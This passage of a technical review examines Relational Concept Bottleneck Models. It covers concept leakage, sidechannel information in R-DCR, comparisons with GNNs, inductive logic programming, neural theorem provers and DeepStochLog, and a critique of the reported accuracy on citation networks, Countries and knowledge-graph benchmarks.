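A concept explanation starts from the concept scores and does not cover how the encoder computed them. This omission matters little in rock-paper-scissors, because anyone can check the picture to see whether the hand shows paper.

The gap is much larger in the citation networks. The concepts there are the classes of neighbouring documents, so the model explains the topic of one document by the topic of another. Barbiero and colleagues first trained a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard GNN, on the same data and used its last embeddings, rather than the documents' words alone, as the input features for the R-CBMs. They describe only one exception, a test with a quarter of the usual labels, in which the models used the documents' original features.

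The GCN has two layers, so the features of a document u already contain information from documents up to two links away. If the GCN treats citations as two-way links, as is usual, u's features also include information about v, the document the model is classifying. The rule "v is about neural networks because it cites u, which is about neural networks" therefore explains only the last step of the prediction and leaves out the GCN's earlier processing, which is much of the computation.

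The experiments on Countries start similarly, with input features from DistMult, a model that learns a vector for each entity from the facts in a knowledge graph.

### Concept leakage

A concept score can also contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose an encoder gives parent(Abe, Homer) a score of 0.95 when Abe has grandchildren and 0.85 when he does not. A person would read both scores as "yes", but a task predictor could use the difference to predict grandparenthood without using the scores that identify Homer's children. This is called concept leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that people can then no longer read a score as the probability of the concept.

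High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, since scores of 0.95 and 0.85 both count as correct but the difference between them can carry extra information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a method for reducing leakage on six families of CBMs and found that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that leakage can also cause interventions to lower accuracy, because entering a concept's true value removes the extra information. This would be consistent with R-CBM-Deep's incomplete recovery on rock-paper-scissors, although the published results cannot confirm it.

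Parisini and Chakraborti (2025) introduced two measures of leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Concepts-task leakage is the information a predicted concept carries about the answer beyond what the concept's true value carries. Interconcept leakage is the extra information predicted concepts carry about one another. They found both measures strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions.

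They also found both kinds of leakage in concept embedding models, which produce the kind of embeddings that DCR takes as input. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a single training run in which a concept embedding model had roughly twice the leakage of an ordinary CBM, with concepts-task leakage of 0.098 against 0.052 and interconcept leakage of 0.024 against 0.012.

These embeddings can control DCR's answer even though they don't enter its final calculation directly. If every concept score is 0 or 1, the sign network can make a rule true by matching the sign of each relevant concept to its score, or false by getting one sign wrong. It could in principle produce any answer from any set of concepts. Debot, Giannini and colleagues, a group that includes all five R-CBM researchers, proved a similar result for their own model, which chooses from a fixed list of learned rules that people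 can inspect before using it. They point out that if the rules are uninformative, choosing a rule amounts to choosing the answer. They train their model to prefer rules that resemble the concepts in typical positive cases.

An experiment in the DCR paper suggests that this matters in practice. Barbiero and colleagues trained DCR on three facial attributes and tested it on three, two of which were new. Models that used only concept scores did little better than guessing, while DCR still predicted well. The researchers attribute this to the additional information in the embeddings, which they present as a strength. That information improves accuracy, but it also means that the concepts named in the rule cannot fully account for the answer.

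Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, classify DCR as a model with a "sidechannel", a path by which information reaches the answer without passing through the concepts. They distinguish whether a person can follow the function that produces the answer from whether that function uses only interpretable inputs. R-CBM-Linear meets both criteria if its concepts do not leak. R-CBM-Deep meets only the second, and R-CBM-Emb meets neither. R-DCR meets the first but only partly meets the second, because its embeddings help choose the rule. The R-CBM paper's description of R-DCR as "fully interpretable" is therefore too strong.

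Debot and Marra measure reliance on the sidechannel by replacing it with a value that does not depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. They found that leading sidechannel models relied heavily on the sidechannel when trained only for accuracy, and that a training penalty reduced this reliance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a predictor to the bottleneck can substantially reduce its performance on the task, which is a reason to tolerate some reliance on the sidechannel.

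There appears to be no published test of leakage or sidechannel use in an R-CBM. Barbiero and colleagues report none, and the measurements above come from models without relational concepts. In the DCR paper, they warn that a network trained without concept labels can use its concept scores as a hidden code. To prevent this, they force each score to 0 or 1 during training. R-DCR-Low, a version of R-DCR that learns from only five labelled examples per predicate, uses a similar safeguard, but the standard R-DCR does not. Forcing scores to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, and information can still pass through the embeddings.

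## Comparison with graph neural networks and neural-symbolic systems

A GNN needs a graph and task labels. An R-CBM also needs a template and labels for its concepts, but it produces concept scores that the user can read and correct. Neural-symbolic systems need different inputs, which can include the complete rules. Two systems with the same accuracy may therefore have been given very different amounts of information.

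### What the user has to supply

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the oldest of these approaches. An ILP system searches for logical rules that fit the known facts, and the user has to limit the search. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) describes mode declarations as the most popular way to do this. For example, modeb(2, parent(+person, −person)) lets a rule's condition use *parent* at most twice, each time leading from a person already in the rule to a possibly new one. This allows the grandparent rule. Barbiero and colleagues compare their templates to mode declarations because both define which rules a system can find.

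Neural Theorem Provers (NTPs) replace the search with training. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, also use Abe, Homer and Bart as their example. The user of an NTP supplies the shape of a rule, such as

r(X, Y) :- s(X, Z), t(Z, Y)

and the number of copies to train. The predicates r, s and t start out as unknown vectors. Training adjusts them until the rule helps to prove known facts but not made-up ones, and the system then translates each vector into the nearest known predicate. A proof scores as high as its weakest match and an answer as high as its best proof, which is the same use of minimum and maximum as in R-DCR. On the Countries dataset, an NTP trained jointly with another model learned that a country in a region lies wherever the region lies. R-DCR learned the same rule seven years later.

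NTPs can learn rules without enumerating every possible one. With the 237 relations of FB15k-237 there are 56,169 ways to fill s and t, but the user can train a few copies of the rule and use gradient descent to select the predicates. Barbiero and colleagues are therefore not quite right that NTPs "enumerate all possible rules" and so cannot handle many predicates. NTPs do scale poorly, but much of the problem comes from the proofs. Any predicate matches any other to some degree, so few proofs fail early and the network has to represent nearly all of them up to a set depth. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) addresses this by training a function to propose rules for each goal, much as R-DCR builds a rule for each case.

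R-DCR's template fixes which atoms a rule can use. Each atom can appear in the rule, appear negated or drop out, so a template with m atoms allows 3ᵐ rules, which is 9 for grandparents and 81 for the four-atom Countries template. NTP rules, unlike R-DCR's, have no negation. But an R-DCR user who doesn't know which relations matter has to list them all. For a two-link chain in FB15k-237, that means 474 atoms in every grounding.

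DeepStochLog requires the most work from its user, who writes the rules in full. Training then adjusts the rules' probabilities and the neural networks that recognise the inputs. Because the user supplies the rules, the system can learn without concept labels. In *DeepStochLog*, Winters, Marra and colleagues (2021) gave the system the rule for addition and pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums. It learned to recognise the digits well enough to get 97.9% of single-digit sums right.

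| System | What the user supplies | What the system works out |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | A graph and labelled answers | Vectors with no individual meanings |
| ILP | Facts, examples and limits on the rules | The rules |
| NTP | Facts and the shapes of rules | The predicates in each rule |
| DeepStochLog | Complete rules and labelled answers | How to recognise the inputs, and rule probabilities |
| R-DCR | A template, labelled concepts and labelled answers | Concept scores, and a rule for each case |

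A user can read the rules of an ILP system, an NTP or DeepStochLog before relying on them, but R-DCR produces its rules only as it processes each case.

### Accuracy on the seven datasets

Barbiero and colleagues compared their models with DeepStochLog, standard CBMs and "relational black boxes" (a GCN for the citation networks and DistMult for Countries). They did not run an ILP system or an NTP on these datasets.

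The scores below are out of 100. They are ROC-AUC for the two games, accuracy for the citation networks and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for Countries. For MRR, the model ranks the candidate answers to each question, and the score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.53, or 53 out of 100.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hanoi | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Countries S1 | Countries S2 |
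|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational black box | 100.00 | 98.77 | 76.66 | 68.32 | 74.93 | 91.56 | 87.87 |
| DeepStochLog | 100.00 | 100.00 | 77.52 | 67.03 | 74.88 | – | – |
| Best standard CBM | 64.48 | 54.94 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Flat-CBM | 50.74 | 82.91 | too slow | too slow | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| R-CBM-Linear | 51.04 | 100.00 | 76.37 | 67.16 | 64.46 | 93.81 | 92.27 |
| R-CBM-Deep | 100.00 | 100.00 | 78.42 | 66.92 | 75.36 | 92.75 | 91.81 |
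| R-DCR | 98.77 | 99.99 | 78.30 | 66.84 | 75.86 | 98.33 | 92.19 |

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that R-CBMs have "at most a 1% loss in accuracy" compared with relational black boxes, and they name Citeseer as the worst case. On Citeseer, however, the best R-CBM loses 1.2 points, R-CBM-Deep loses 1.4, and R-DCR loses 1.5. R-DCR's loss is about equal to the standard deviation of its training runs, and R-CBM-Deep's is nearly twice its standard deviation. Neither model loses more than 1.5 points on any dataset, so the claim only slightly understates their losses.

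It is wrong for R-CBM-Linear, which loses 10.5 points on PubMed and 49 on rock-paper-scissors. A weighted sum cannot represent the game. The PubMed result is harder to explain, but its standard deviation of 9.5 points suggests that some training runs went badly.

The claim also leaves out another black-box model in the same results, a GCN with an added step that Barbiero and colleagues call "C&S". The name is probably short for "correct and smooth", a method that adjusts predictions using the labels of nearby documents. This model scored 78.64 on PubMed, 2.8 points above R-DCR, but did much worse than R-DCR on Cora.

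R-DCR's largest gain, nearly 7 points, is on Countries S1, which has only 20 test countries. If each counts once, moving the correct answer from second place to first for three of them would raise the MRR by 7.5 points. The appendix is also inconsistent about which encoder the R-CBMs used. One passage says DistMult, like the black box, and another says ComplEx, a similar model that can also represent one-way relations. DistMult cannot, because it gives "France is in Europe" and "Europe is in France" the same score. If the R-CBMs used ComplEx, part of the gain may come from the better encoder.

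Rocktäschel and Riedel also used a harder version, S3, in which the model may have to go through two neighbouring countries to work out where a third is. ComplEx's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 99 on S1 to 48 on S3. Barbiero and colleagues tested only S1 and S2.

### Stronger GCNs on the same citation networks

Matching a black-box model is weak evidence of good performance if that model performs poorly. Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced the GCN in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) and reported much higher scores on the citation networks than the GCN achieves in the R-CBM experiments. *A Graph Convolutional Network Composition Framework for Semi-supervised Classification* (2020) reports even higher scores after thorough tuning. All of these results use the standard splits.

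| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN in the R-CBM experiments | 76.66 | 68.32 | 74.93 |
| R-DCR | 78.30 | 66.84 | 75.86 |
| GCN, original results | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| GCN, thoroughly tuned | 83.5 | 72.3 | 79.3 |

R-DCR is 3.1 to 3.5 points behind the original GCN on each dataset, and up to 5.5 points behind the tuned one. The comparison with the tuned GCN is a little unfair, because the R-CBMs take their input features from the weaker original and might improve with a stronger one. The experiments support the claim that an R-CBM loses little accuracy relative to the GCN that supplies its features.

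The GCN features probably contribute much to DeepStochLog's performance in the R-CBM experiments, where it scored 77.52 on Cora and 67.03 on Citeseer. When Winters and colleagues ran DeepStochLog without GCN features, it scored 69.4 and 65.0. They noted that GCNs had an advantage because they use the features of neighbouring documents.

Another clue comes from label propagation, an older method that spreads known topics along citations and ignores the documents' text. It resembles R-DCR's rule for Cora, that a document shares the topic of one it cites. Label propagation scores 68.0 on Cora but only 45.3 on Citeseer, so on Citeseer at least, the rule would predict poorly without good text features. Barbiero and colleagues report no results for R-CBMs without GCN features when all the training labels are available.

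### Large knowledge graphs

For WN18RR and FB15k-237, Barbiero and colleagues took their competitors' results from earlier papers. These are some of the MRR scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Type | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | Entity vectors | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| ComplEx | Entity vectors | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| ComplEx-N3 | Entity vectors | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| RNNLogic | Learned rules and vectors | 0.48 | 0.34 |
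| R-CBM-Emb | R-CBM, black box | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| R-DCR | R-CBM with rules | 0.47 | 0.35 |

R-DCR is competitive here, which is a good result for a model that produces rules. It beats DistMult and ComplEx, but on both graphs it is behind ComplEx-N3, a version of ComplEx with a different training penalty. Barbiero and colleagues' claim that R-DCR beats standard models based on entity vectors therefore holds for only some of those models.

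At least one of the figures reported for LatentLogic, a competing rule learner, must be wrong. The results list an MRR of 0.48 on WN18RR, with the correct answer ranked first 49.7% of the time. Each first-place ranking contributes 1 to the average that gives the MRR, so the MRR must be at least 0.497.

The difference between R-CBM-Emb and R-DCR suggests that using readable rules lowers the score by 0.02 on WN18RR and not at all on FB15k-237. The relational bottleneck's contribution is harder to estimate because the R-CBMs on WN18RR start from RotatE, another model that learns entity vectors, and the results do not include RotatE alone. The experiments in *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* included such a control, and there the rules brought only a small gain.

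None of the black-box models in this comparison is a GNN. *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an obvious candidate, designed for predicting missing links. It represents a pair of entities by combining information along the paths between them, using a learned version of a classic shortest-path algorithm, so it can follow a chain from Abe through Homer to Bart without a template. The claim that R-CBMs match GNNs is based on results from the smaller datasets.

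### Towers with more disks

To test how well R-CBMs handle additional entities, Barbiero and colleagues trained models on towers of three disks and tested them on taller ones. The Flat-CBM, which has a fixed number of inputs, failed on towers of four or more disks. The R-CBMs' ROC-AUC fell gradually, from about 100 with three disks to about 85 with seven.

Barbiero and colleagues do not explain the decline, but the maximum is a likely cause. In training, the tower contains only the disk in question and the two extra disks, so if neither extra disk is underneath, the disk must be at the bottom. In a taller tower, some other disk could be underneath.

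In a stack of five disks with sizes 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 from top to bottom, the disk of size 4 is badly positioned because it rests on a smaller one. But this disk and the two above it look exactly like a complete three-disk tower in the right order. A predictor trained on such towers will give this grounding a high score, and the other groundings cannot lower the maximum below that score.

This is the same limit one-step R-CBMs have with "only child", because adding a disk can make "no disk lies underneath" false. Concept errors may also contribute to the decline, since a seven-disk tower has 42 ordered pairs of disks to score, compared with 6 for a three-disk tower. Repeating the test with correct concept scores would show how much of the decline is due to the maximum.

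### Fewer labels

Barbiero and colleagues also reduced the number of labelled training documents in Citeseer. The full labelled training set has 120 documents, 20 for each of six topics, according to *A Safe Semi-supervised Graph Convolution Network* (2022).

| Share of labels | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.32 | 66.02 | 46.46 | 7.70 |
| R-CBM-Linear | 67.16 | 65.96 | 57.07 | 16.92 |
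| R-CBM-Deep | 66.92 | 64.08 | 56.59 | 12.25 |
| R-DCR | 66.89 | 66.42 | 52.30 | 16.52 |

*Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a growing advantage for R-CBMs as labels become scarce. With 75% of labels, only R-DCR is ahead of the GCN, by 0.4 points. At 50% the advantage is clear, at 6 to 11 points. At 25% it means very little, because the R-CBMs score at or below the roughly 16.7% expected from guessing at random among six topics. The GCN's score of 7.70 has a standard deviation of zero, as expected if it gave every document the same uncommon topic in every run.

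The evidence for an advantage comes from one label level on one dataset. Barbiero and colleagues suggest that the predictions about neighbouring documents act as a regulariser, discouraging the model from fitting chance patterns in a small training set. Another possibility is that any second network trained on the GCN's features would help. A comparison with a standard MLP given the same features would have tested this.

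With five labelled examples per predicate, R-DCR-Low scored 98.11 on rock-paper-scissors and 90.62 on Hanoi, against 98.77 and 99.99 for the standard R-DCR. Barbiero and colleagues attribute the good result on rock-paper-scissors to each hand showing only one of the three shapes. The Hanoi relations, *larger* and *top*, were harder to learn from five examples. R-DCR-Low also uses a second task predictor, like the one in R-CBM-Deep, but only during training, because the signal from the rules is too noisy at first to teach the encoder.

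### Later graph and relational bottlenecks

Several later models have similar names but solve different problems. In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) learn a single graph that links concepts, such as "wings" and "feathers", and use it for every image. Correcting one concept also changes the scores of related ones. On the bird photographs, adding the graph to a CBM raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 80.0% but lowered its concept ROC-AUC from 70.4 to 68.3. The model makes predictions about one image at a time and cannot represent Homer as Bart's parent. Xu and colleagues do not compare it with R-CBMs. *ReCBM* (2026) also concerns relations between concepts, such as one implying or excluding another.

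*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a concept layer to a GNN that classifies whole graphs, such as molecules. The concepts are small patterns of connected nodes. The method finds these patterns in the data and keeps those most informative about the class, so nobody has to write templates or label concepts. People interpret the patterns afterwards. In one molecular dataset, two of the most important patterns were ring structures that biochemists already associated with the drug activity in question. The model was 86.1% accurate on that dataset, compared with 82.6% for the standard GNN it was based on.

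Niu and colleagues tested their method against more than 20 others, but not against R-CBMs. A direct comparison would be difficult because their model predicts a property of a whole graph, while an R-CBM predicts facts about particular entities in a graph.

*Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026) is closest in spirit to the R-CBM. It uses existing AI models that accept both images and text, without further training. The model first describes an image in up to five relations, such as "pancake, is on, plate", and rates the importance of each. It then answers the question from these relations without access to the image.

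Yamaguchi and Nishida combine the relations by multiplying the probabilities that each one gives to an answer. This works like "and", so an answer needs some support from every relation, whereas the maximum in an R-CBM works like "or" and needs only one good grounding. With Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models they tested, the method answered 55.0% of questions correctly on GQA, a test of reasoning about images. A version limited to separate concepts scored 46.7%, and the same model answering directly from the image scored 60.7%. Replacing the relations with irrelevant ones reduced accuracy to 12.4%, so the answers depend on the relations.

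This approach removes the need for templates and concept labels, the main burdens on an R-CBM's user. But the model receives both the image and the question when it generates the relations, so it can include the answer in one of them, in which case the second step explains little. Yamaguchi and Nishida cite the Deep Concept Reasoner but do not compare their method with its relational version or any other R-CBM.
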